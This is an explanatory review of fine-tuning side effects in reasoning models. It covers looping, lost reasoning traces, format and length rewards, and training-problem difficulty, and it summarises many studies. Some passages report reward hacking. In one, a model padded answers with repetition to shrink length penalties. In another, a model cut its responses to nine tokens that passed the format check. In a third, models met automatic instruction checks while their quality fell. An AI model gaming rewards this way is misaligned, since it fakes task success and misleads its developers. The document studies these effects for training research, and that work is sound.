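The two studies differ on whether model size affects looping. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less than smaller ones from the same family. With greedy decoding on AIME problems, the distilled Qwen models looped in 76 percent of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49 percent at 7 billion and 37 percent at 32 billion. Duan and colleagues reported no significant relationship between size and looping and concluded that limited capacity is not the cause.

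Counting the two kinds of loop separately resolves part of this disagreement. As the Qwen3 reasoning models get larger, statement loops become rarer and numerical loops become more common, so the totals change little, at 29, 27 and 31 percent. Statement loops also become rarer with size in the distilled Qwen models. Larger models may therefore be less prone to repeating sentences but no less prone to repeating digits.

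The studies also used different problems and settings. Duan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. In their tests, the distilled 7B model looped on 7 percent of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with the 49 percent that Pipis and colleagues measured with greedy decoding on the 2024 and 2025 contests.

Xu and colleagues also found that smaller models fell into loops earlier and more often. They used a separate set of prompts, also called LoopBench.

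### Before and after reinforcement learning

In an appendix, Pipis and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could cause loops the same way imitation does. Reinforcement learning roughly amounts to sampling several responses and training on the correct ones, so the model imitates a better version of itself. If some steps in those responses are too hard to learn, easy restarts could become more likely relative to those steps.

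They did not test this argument directly, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect than in imitation. A model's best responses are probably closer to its usual ones than a 32-billion-parameter teacher's responses are to a 1.5-billion-parameter student's. Looping responses also rarely reach an answer, so a reward for correctness would seldom reinforce them.

The Phi-4 models allow a direct comparison. Phi-4-reasoning learned by imitation, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

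| Test | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| LoopBench, numerical loops | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| LoopBench, statement loops | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| LoopBench, total | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| AIME, greedy decoding | 43% | 45% |

Chance could easily produce differences this small, so reinforcement learning neither caused most of these loops nor removed them. But because the training was light, the comparison provides little evidence about longer runs.

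The Phi-4 models are also the only exception to the rule that harder problems cause more loops, as they looped more often on easy AIME problems. Pipis and colleagues read some of the responses and found that the models often solved the problem, presented the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The hard-step explanation fits these loops only if stopping is a step that the models did not learn well.

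In a second comparison, *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B to diagnose conditions in mothers and children, first on example responses and then with reinforcement learning. With a limit of 3,000 tokens per response, the model failed to give a usable diagnosis in 93 of 434 test cases before reinforcement learning and in 94 after it. Almost all of the failed responses reached the token limit before the reasoning trace ended.

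As with Phi-4, the model often had trouble stopping after it had settled on an answer. In 75 of the 94 unfinished responses after reinforcement learning, a program could find an explicit choice of diagnosis. When Adewuyi and colleagues made the model finish its response, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75 cases. In one trace, the model kept writing "Let's go with gastroschisis" and then checking for other conditions.

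Counting how often a response repeats a diagnosis does not distinguish these failures from normal responses. Adewuyi and colleagues first set the threshold at two mentions in the last 500 tokens of the trace. This flagged 95 percent of the unfinished responses in which they had found that the model chose a diagnosis. But it also flagged 338 of the 340 responses (99.4 percent) that finished with a usable answer, because a normal discussion of a case mentions the likely diagnosis several times.

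Repeated decisions are a better sign. The model explicitly chose the same diagnosis at least twice in 35 of the 75 unfinished responses, or 47 percent, but in only 4 percent of the finished ones.

Reinforcement learning may have made the model more likely to repeat a diagnosis. Across all 434 cases, the number of traces in which it chose the same diagnosis at least twice rose from 72 to 91. However, Adewuyi and colleagues developed their rules for finding such choices on responses from the second version, so the rules may work better on that version. The way the model repeats itself may still have changed, even though the numbers of unfinished responses are nearly equal.

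The reinforcement learning also had little opportunity to affect looping. It consisted of one pass through 1,000 cases, and the responses came from a frozen copy of the first version, so the model received no feedback on loops it developed during training. The reward did not penalize repetition, although repeating a relevant finding or treatment earned no extra points. The model's accuracy barely changed either. When it answered without a reasoning trace, it diagnosed both cases correctly in 53.5 percent of pairs, up from 52.1 percent.

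Comparisons between finished models also give little reason to think that rewards cause repetition. QwQ-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, is the same size as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned by imitation. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent of its responses and the distilled model in 37 percent. On LoopBench, their rates of statement loops were 5.8 and 36.0 percent. These results show that a model can go through extensive reinforcement learning and still rarely repeat its sentences. They do not prove that reinforcement learning protects against looping, because the two models differ in other ways and QwQ-32B had more numerical loops.

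### Rewards that pay for repetition

The reward that Adewuyi and colleagues used had no term for length. A reward that depends on length can have a different effect. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such a reward to control how response length grew during reinforcement learning. It favored shorter correct responses and gave longer wrong responses a smaller penalty than shorter wrong ones. The aim was to encourage a model to think longer about problems it could not yet solve.

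This gave the model another way to increase its reward. When it had little chance of solving a problem, it could still reduce its penalty by writing more, and the easiest way to do that was to repeat itself. After enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues countered this with an n-gram penalty, which applies when a sequence of n consecutive tokens appears again. It worked better when they applied it to the repeated tokens than to the whole response. A single penalty for a response of several thousand tokens gives the model little information about which part to change. A model could still avoid the n-gram penalty by restating the same argument in new words.

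Ordinary GRPO has a weaker form of the same bias, because it divides each response's loss by its length. A looping response that runs out of tokens is usually long and wrong, so it receives one of the smallest penalties per token in its group. If every response to the question fails, it receives no penalty. This could let existing loops survive training. It is less likely to create new ones, because a longer wrong answer does not earn a higher reward.

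### Using loops as rejected examples

Preference training can target loops more directly, since a looping response is an obvious choice for the rejected response in a pair. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DharmaOCR* with models that transcribe scanned pages. These are not reasoning models, but they too can repeat a word or phrase until they reach the token limit.

Cardoso and colleagues, who work for the company that develops DharmaOCR, first trained five models on transcriptions of pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. To build preference pairs, they had a large language model score four models' transcriptions of each page along with the reference transcription. They kept about 49,000 pairs with clear differences in quality and deliberately included looping transcriptions as rejected examples. They then trained the models with DPO.

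The table shows the share of 496 test pages on which each model looped until it reached the limit, and the average time per page before and after DPO.

| Model | Loops, original model | Loops after SFT | Loops after SFT and DPO | Seconds per page, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% | 1.43 → 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% | 1.88 → 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% | 2.86 → 3.06 |
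| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% | 1.76 → 1.67 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% | 2.72 → 2.73 |

DPO reduced loops in all five models. The largest relative reduction, 87.6 percent for Nanonets-OCR2-3B, corresponds to a drop from about eight pages to one. Gemma-3-4B provides stronger evidence, because its count fell from about 80 pages to 20. (For olmOCR-2-7B, the paper also gives a rate of 0.60 percent after DPO in another place, a difference of one page.)

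DPO may work here because it also makes a particular bad transcription less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning only shows a model good ones. When a response loops until it reaches the length limit, much of the text is repetition, so many of the tokens that DPO makes less likely belong to the loop. But Cardoso and colleagues did not run DPO without the looping examples, so some of the improvement could come from the other pairs, which also taught the models to prefer more accurate transcriptions.

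Supervised fine-tuning raised the number of pages with loops from about three to 16 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. DPO then lowered it to seven, still above the original model. The model's transcription score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.549 to 0.819 with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 0.793 with DPO. For Gemma-3-4B, supervised fine-tuning of all the weights halved the loop rate, but fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, raised it from 34 to 52 percent.

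Cardoso and colleagues also argue that loops take up a lot of computing time, because one looping page can occupy a processor for as long as many normal ones. They timed the processing of three sets of documents and estimated that it would have taken 42, 10 and 4 percent less time if every looping page had needed only the average time. In the set with the largest saving, which took 7.3 minutes in total, the looping pages were still running almost three minutes after all the others had finished. Normal pages also took 15 to 71 percent longer while a loop was running alongside them.

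These estimates describe the time that removing every loop might save, not the time that DPO saved. In three of the five models, time per page stayed the same or rose slightly after DPO, and in Nanonets-OCR2-3B it fell by 5 percent. The only large reduction was 16 percent, in Gemma-3-4B, which had by far the most loops before DPO. The 22 percent saving that the paper reports for its larger final model came from quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision.

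## Why does a fine-tuned model stop following its template?

A model may never have learned its template, or later training may have taught it to leave parts out. Supervised fine-tuning on data without reasoning traces has caused the most complete losses, with valid traces disappearing altogether on some tasks. Reward-guided fine-tuning more often teaches a model the one format that its reward recognizes, and the model may then use that format even when a user asks for another. Each cause tends to leave a different kind of faulty response:

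| Cause | Typical faulty response |
|---|---|
| The base model never learned the template | A continuation of the prompt, or an answer outside the tags |
| The training data had no reasoning traces | An answer with no trace, or with an empty pair of think tags |
| The reward checked only the answer | A correct answer in the format used in training, not the one the user requested |
| The format reward accepted empty parts | All the tags in order, with almost nothing between them |
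| Truncation | A trace that opens and never closes, with no answer after it |

### A template the base model never learned

Liu and colleagues tested two base models with several prompts before any reinforcement learning. The R1 template, with its think and answer tags, ends with an open think tag, from which the model continues. The Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

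| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question after four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Each column describes a single model with fixed weights, so the 7B model may be able to do mathematics despite its score of 0.0. It may have continued the prompt without answering, or solved problems but put the results in a part of the output that the grading program did not check.

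Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a question with no template the prompt closest to their training data. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, attempted an answer more often with a suitable template than without one, and the R1 template worked best for them.

### How much of a gain is learned format?

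Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO without the division by length. They tried the R1 template, the Qwen template and the question alone. With a suitable set of training questions, accuracy reached about 40 percent in all three cases.

The apparent gain therefore depends on the prompt. It is about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with the question alone. About 25 of the 32 points came from restoring ability that the model had already shown when given the question alone.

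This experiment did not include the 7B model, so it does not show a recovery from 0.0. But the 7B model's gain also depends on the baseline. After training with the Qwen template, it scored 51.4 percent, which is 24.9 points above its starting score with that template but only 13.2 points above its starting score with no template.

Results from different sets of training questions also suggest that some of the gain did not come from learning new mathematics. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K's school arithmetic gave the best results and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. With the R1 template, which suited the model poorly, narrow question sets led to lower final scores.

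Recovered points are useful to someone whose software requires the template, but they are not evidence that the model has become better at mathematics. A fair test of mathematical improvement would use the base model's score with its best prompt as the baseline.

### Training data without reasoning traces

A reasoning model can also stop following a template it once followed. Organizations often adapt models with question-answer pairs that contain no reasoning traces. Supervised fine-tuning on such data teaches a model to answer immediately.

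In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist and colleagues measured this loss in four reasoning models. They fine-tuned each one on 2,674 chemistry questions, whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a programming benchmark. They sorted the traces into four classes:

- **Valid:** the trace is complete, contains text and is separable from the answer.
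- **Empty:** the tags are there, with nothing between them.
- **Missing:** a program can find no trace.
- **Truncated:** the trace begins but never closes.

The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning, with each model's default way of formatting examples that have no trace.

| Model | Valid traces, chemistry | Accuracy, chemistry | Valid traces, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Main fault |
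|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 0.0 | 28.9 → 54.1 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 95.3 → 79.5 | Empty |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 → 0.2 | 32.4 → 54.5 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 85.9 → 69.9 | Missing |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 → 0.0 | 34.0 → 53.5 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.4 | Missing |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 → 59.2 | 23.8 → 19.9 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.5 → 41.4 | Truncated |

In three of the models, chemistry accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points while valid traces almost disappeared, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who tracked only accuracy.

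Accuracy on GSM8K fell in all four models, but Qwen3-8B could clearly still reason about arithmetic. When it wrote a valid trace after training, it was right 98.4 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent before training. In a small audit, another language model judged 94 of 100 traces correct before training and 92 of 100 after. The questions on which Qwen3-8B still wrote valid traces may have been the easier ones.

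Most of Qwen3-8B's lost accuracy on GSM8K seems to come from truncated traces rather than empty ones. The share of truncated traces rose by 16.6 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 15.8. If every truncated response was wrong, about 93 percent of the responses with empty traces must have been right.

When a training example has no reasoning trace, a developer can put an empty pair of think tags before the answer or leave the tags out, and this choice also affects whether the fine-tuned model produces valid traces. For Llama-R1-8B, empty tags preserved valid traces in 71 percent of chemistry responses, while leaving the tags out preserved almost none. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without the tags, keeping 96 percent of its traces valid, compared with 60 percent with empty tags. For both of these models and Olmo-3-7B, the model's default format did more harm than the alternative.

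Twist and colleagues also tried keeping the empty tags but excluding them from the training loss, so that the model did not learn to produce them. Qwen3-8B then wrote valid traces for 81 percent of chemistry questions and nearly all GSM8K questions. But its chemistry accuracy was 42.8 percent, compared with 54.1 percent under ordinary fine-tuning.

These results come from supervised training, and the mechanism does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes an empty trace more likely because the model learns to reproduce text that contains one. In reinforcement learning, a response becomes more likely only if the model writes it and it scores well, so training cannot reinforce empty traces if the model always writes full ones.

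The risk is greater when a model already skips some of its traces. If the reward depends only on the answer, a correct response without a trace gets the same advantage as a correct response with one. GRPO then divides by length, which gives each token of the shorter response more weight. Reinforcement learning after this kind of supervised fine-tuning could therefore make the model skip its traces more often, although Twist and colleagues did not test that.

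### Repairing a lost trace with preference pairs

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, describe a loss of reasoning traces and an attempt to repair it. They adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. For the 8B model, they removed the trace from a quarter of the supervised examples so the model could still answer without reasoning when required.

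Cheng and colleagues then sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, and 64.5 percent had no reasoning in the trace, much more than a quarter. The figure was 13.2 percent for the 30B model, whose examples they had not stripped in this way. They suggest that an empty pair of tags is especially easy to learn because the closing tag almost always follows the opening one. In some responses, the model closed an empty trace and then worked through the problem in its answer.

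Cheng and colleagues used DPO to restore the trace. A judge model scored the four responses to each prompt, and they used these scores to build 12,204 preference pairs for the 8B model. A response without a trace could be the preferred response in a pair only if its overall score was high enough.

Before DPO, the 8B model left its trace empty on six of eight test prompts. After DPO, it left none empty, and its reasoning across the eight prompts grew from 211 to 2,652 tokens. But eight prompts are too few to estimate how much of the 64.5 percent remained, because zero failures in eight is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 31 percent.

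The 8B model's average score on a set of Cantonese and Hong Kong benchmarks also recovered only partly. It fell from 69.5 to 49.0 with supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 59.2 with DPO.

DPO damaged another part of the format. The benchmark prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option. The share of answers that complied fell from 99 percent before supervised fine-tuning to 70 percent after it and 10 percent after DPO. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop after DPO to their preference pairs, which required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one and did not reward following instructions. The grading program looked for the letter at the start of the response, so the scores after DPO probably understate how well the models could answer the questions.

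The Ling team avoided this problem with a separate DPO stage for format alone. The two responses in each pair differed only in formatting. The team also computed the loss only on the formatting, so training did not make sound reasoning in a rejected response less likely.

After this stage, scores rose on all seven benchmarks in their comparison, by an average of 2.1 points. The largest increase, from 57.1 to 63.7 percent, was on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The chosen responses contained no better reasoning than the rejected ones, so most of the improvement probably came from answers that the grader could now read.

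### Rewards that check only the answer

A reward that checks only the boxed answer does not encourage a model to keep following other formats. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after such training. The model initially used a requested format based on hash signs in 95 percent of its GSM8K responses. After reinforcement learning with boxed answers, this share fell to between 21 and 60 percent in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 percentage points in the fifth. The runs used different random seeds, so a study with a single run could easily have missed the effect or exaggerated it.

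Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested a wider range of instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds requirements such as "no commas", "all lowercase" or "exactly three bullet points" to 420 mathematics problems. They trained four base models in several ways and measured how often a response met every requirement:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
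|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 16.0% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 7.9% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| GRPO alone | 9.5% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| GRPO alone, with a format reward | 11.0% | 14.5% | 7.6% | 7.9% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning weaken instruction following. Their results support this better for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning (GRPO) after supervised fine-tuning changed the number of prompts a model followed by at most three out of 420. GRPO alone caused a large drop only in Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 prompts to 44. However, the base models met so few requirements before training that their scores had little room to fall.

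The format reward gave 0.1 for including the think tags, which have nothing to do with commas or bullet points. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its ability to follow the other instructions. Perhaps this reward made training change the model less overall, since accuracy also improved less, to 24.8 percent instead of 28.4 percent.

Longer reasoning may be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several limits on response length. Before this training, the model met all requirements on 17.1 percent of prompts. Afterward, it met them on 19.1 percent with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and 14.3 percent with a limit of about 8,000. Mathematics accuracy fell from 36.1 percent to 28.7 percent with the short limit and rose to 39.8 percent with the long one.

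They suggest that a long trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the instruction at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B then met all requirements on 59.3 percent of prompts, up from 43.8 percent, but it solved fewer problems.

Models are even worse at following instructions about the reasoning trace. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that six finished reasoning models followed such instructions 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent when the same instructions applied to the final response. The study did not test these models before their reasoning training, so its results cannot show whether that training caused the weakness. Supervised fine-tuning on suitable examples raised one model's compliance from 11 to 27 percent.

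### Rewards that check the format

The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward was a weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside think tags. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the format reward's weight as 0.1 relative to accuracy, but Guo and colleagues describe equal weights.

The format reward did not guarantee a well-formed response. On 500 competition problems, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave more unformatted responses than its base model, even excluding truncated ones. The unformatted responses averaged about 7,900 characters, compared with 5,000 for correct responses, so the model may have stopped following the format mainly when it wrote at length.

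Under GRPO, the format reward can matter even when its weight λ is small. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, but four have the right format. Those four earn λ and the others earn 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both λ/2. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive λ, and the model learns only about format from this question. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be +λ/2 and −λ/2.

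Verma recommends multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for being well formatted:

| Response | Rewards added | Rewards multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 1 + λ | 1 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | λ | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the answer and format rewards can prevent learning early in training, because a model that never gets both right in the same response always earns zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B would probably have this problem early on with the R1 template. Adding the rewards instead could teach it the tags first.

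Neither method ensures that a trace contains any reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model learned to pick the better of two research ideas. It was rewarded for choosing correctly and for following the required format. Late in training, its responses suddenly grew much longer and its reward collapsed. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to state the choice in that format, and the reward returned to its earlier level. Multiplying the rewards would not have stopped this, because a correct nine-token response earns both.

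A stricter check can at least require some content. After DPO, Cheng and colleagues trained their models with GRPO and gave zero to any response that did not begin with exactly one non-empty trace. The check also rejected placeholders such as "none" and "no reasoning". The 8B model's benchmark average rose from 59.2 to 62.8, and the 30B model's from 64.2 to 73.2. The rewards also covered correctness and language, so the format check may account for little of the gain.

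Requiring a minimum amount of text may encourage padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward with a threshold of three lines inside the thinking tags. The trained model averaged about six lines on GSM8K, about twice the threshold. With one combination of rewards, though, the model often put correct answers in the wrong tag, which lowered its measured accuracy by about nine points.

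The same problem affects rewards for following formatting instructions in general, since a response can pass every automatic check while saying little about what the user asked. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked instructions. The models met more of the formal requirements afterward, but the quality of their responses fell.

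To counter this, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for responses to which a frozen reference model assigns high probability given the request alone. Models trained this way outperformed their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks with detailed grading criteria.

### Traces that never close

After supervised fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues' 30B model hit its limit of 16,384 tokens in 24.9 percent of benchmark responses, typically because it got stuck in a loop in its reasoning trace. DPO reduced this share to 12.5 percent.

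Twist and colleagues found a different cause in Olmo-3-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, 55.1 percent of the model's GSM8K responses had a "truncated" trace, meaning one that starts and never closes, but only 0.4 percent reached the token limit. In nearly all the other truncated responses, the model produced its end token before closing the trace or giving an answer.

Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini to the training data raised the share of unclosed traces to 78.9 percent. None of those responses reached the token limit, so a higher limit would not help. Twist and colleagues suggest that this supervised training may have interacted badly with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but they did not test the idea.

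## Why do the side effects differ from task to task?

The problems a model trains on affect how long its responses are, even on other tasks that may need much less reasoning. Hard training problems tend to lengthen responses and easy ones to shorten them, but the token limit and the starting model can reverse either effect. The largest known effects on chat and simple arithmetic come from supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, not from reward-guided fine-tuning.

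### Why hard training problems lengthen responses

In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of responses that are all right or all wrong. With sixteen responses per group, this happens about 85 percent of the time when the model solves a problem on either 99 percent or 1 percent of attempts. Developers therefore often remove very easy and very hard problems before training, as the developers of *Ministral 3* did. A capable model solves many easy problems every time, so most of the remaining problems need long reasoning. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that a model trained on such problems learns to associate reward with length.

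GRPO compares responses to the same question, so training on hard problems doesn't by itself reward longer responses. If every response to a hard problem takes about 8,000 tokens, no response gains an advantage from its length. Longer responses gain an advantage only if they succeed more often than shorter ones to the same problem. In the two distilled models that Yi and colleagues tested, correct responses were shorter than incorrect ones.

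GRPO's division by length is a better explanation. When only one response in a group of eight is right, the division cannot favor shorter right responses, because there is no other right response to compare it with. It can only weaken the penalty on longer wrong ones. When seven are right, the division mainly favors the shorter right responses. *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Xiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for its own results.

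One study sorted a set of geometry problems with diagrams by how often Qwen2.5-VL solved each one in eight attempts. Problems solved at least 75 percent of the time counted as easy, and those solved 25 percent of the time or less counted as hard. Training with GRPO on only the hard problems made responses much longer and barely improved accuracy. Training on only the easy ones made responses shorter and improved accuracy. The hard set may have included many problems that the model never solved, which would help explain the small gain.

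*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that easy problems have a similar effect on mathematics models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. Training on easy problems shortened responses and strengthened features for direct calculation and concise answers. Training on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts strengthened features for connecting phrases and surface details, such as the letters that label points in a diagram.

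Hard problems can also teach a model to skip its reasoning steps. One model answered a geometry problem with only a boxed 40, which happened to be correct. When only one response in a group is right, it receives the largest possible advantage, so training strongly reinforces a lucky guess. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 30.9 percent on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the hard problems alone, compared with 36.7 percent after training on the full set.

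### Keeping easy problems in the mix

Bounhar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO and no length penalty. The training mix included extra moderately easy problems but excluded any problem the model solved in all sixteen attempts. A shorter second stage used harder problems. The table shows results before training and after both stages, with a limit of about 42,000 tokens per response.

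| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 29,642 | 11,612 | 4.6 | 47.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 21,090 | 9,368 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8,882 | 6,290 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| MATH-500 | 5,466 | 3,162 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2,074 | 1,950 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| GSM-Plus (school arithmetic) | 1,792 | 1,893 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
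| Mean | 11,491 | 5,712 | 61.7 | 68.6 |

Responses shrank by more than half on the two hardest benchmarks but grew by 6 percent on school arithmetic. After the first stage, which contained the extra easy problems, the arithmetic responses were 19 percent longer than at the start. If easy problems had taught the model to be brief in general, these responses should have got shorter too.

The token limit during training may explain this pattern better. Training cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens, and at first more than 15 percent of them reached that limit. The limit puts direct pressure on responses to contest problems, which often run that long, and almost none on responses to school arithmetic. Bounhar and colleagues did not train a comparison model under the same limit without the easy problems, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the easy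 problems.

The rise in mean accuracy comes entirely from Omni-MATH-Hard. Without it, the mean falls slightly, from 73.1 to 72.8 percent. The original model's score of 4.6 percent on that benchmark probably understates its ability, because SmolLM3-3B scored 35.3 percent there despite doing worse on the other three mathematics benchmarks. The original model averaged nearly 30,000 tokens per response, so many of its attempts may have reached the token limit before finishing. Much of the gain could therefore come from the fine-tuned model finishing more responses.

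Some methods control response length directly, using penalties that vary with problem difficulty. *ExpThink* (2026), for instance, sets a length threshold for each problem. However, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that difficulty may not predict well where changing the length improves accuracy.

### The kind of answer a task requires

The same reward can also affect length differently depending on the kind of answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a reward that needs no checker, the log-probability that the model gives to a reference answer after writing its trace. On tasks with answers that a program can verify, traces got shorter at first and then recovered. On other tasks, they shrank to about ten tokens, including the formatting, and never recovered. Longer traces tended to earn lower rewards early in training, which may explain the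 initial drop but not why traces recovered only on the verifiable tasks.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median responses of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter during reinforcement learning on programming, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses had grown. The task may not explain the difference, because the starting models also differed.

### Long habits on other tasks

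Most evidence that response-length patterns spread to other tasks comes from supervised fine-tuning. It shows what patterns a model may already have when reward-guided fine-tuning begins, but it doesn't show the effects of the rewards.

In *Ministral 3*, long traces in the supervised data raised the chat models' science and mathematics scores but also made the models reflect and backtrack excessively. The developers considered this unnatural for a general-purpose chat model. They give no figures for how common it became, and their example is a response to a mathematics problem, so it is unclear how much it affected everyday conversation.

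Stronger models seem to learn useful reasoning from long traces, while weaker models seem to learn only their wordiness. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train four Qwen3 base models on the same 20,480 correct mathematics solutions with long traces. The 14B model also improved substantially outside mathematics, from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on programming and from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on science questions. The 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and its responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models imitate the surface of the traces without learning how to use the steps.

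Response length also depended on training time. It rose sharply at first, then fell as accuracy recovered, with a faster fall in the larger models. Researchers who stopped training early could therefore wrongly conclude that the increase was permanent.

When Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on traces from the arithmetic game Countdown instead, its programming score still rose, from 37.5 to 43.8 percent. The game teaches no programming, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps to try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. However, its score for following instructions fell from 64.2 to 61.3 percent.

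Training on a small set of long traces can substantially reduce a small model's accuracy. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), another supervised study, trained nine chat models on between 8,000 and 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 traces, responses were much longer and accuracy on mathematics had fallen. Gemma-3-1B lost about three-quarters of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 50 to 45 percent and had passed its original score by 16,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B never recovered, scoring 14 percent before training and 11 percent after 220,000 traces.

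The habit also affected simple arithmetic. Luo and colleagues wrote expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require no choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's average response to these grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy dropped by 30 percent. They argue that longer working gives mistakes more chances to accumulate. Length and errors did rise together, but the training could also have made the model worse at arithmetic in other ways.

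Luo and colleagues then trained three of the small models with GRPO. Models that had already learned from long traces quickly began to write less, while the same models without those traces began to write slightly more. The reward and the problems were the same, so whether responses got shorter or longer depended on the starting model. The training limit of 8,192 tokens probably contributed, since it would mostly affect the models that already wrote at length. Models trained on only 8,000 traces remained less accurate and wordier throughout GRPO than models trained on none, but those trained on 128,000 ended up more accurate.

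Even within one task, longer responses can help on some problems and hurt on others. Xiao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with R1-OneVision, a version trained on long traces and then with reinforcement learning. On easy geometry problems, responses grew from 318 to 623 tokens and accuracy fell from 72.7 to 69.5 percent. On hard ones, responses grew from 412 to 835 tokens and accuracy rose from 5.5 to 10.2 percent.

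### What the extra text consists of

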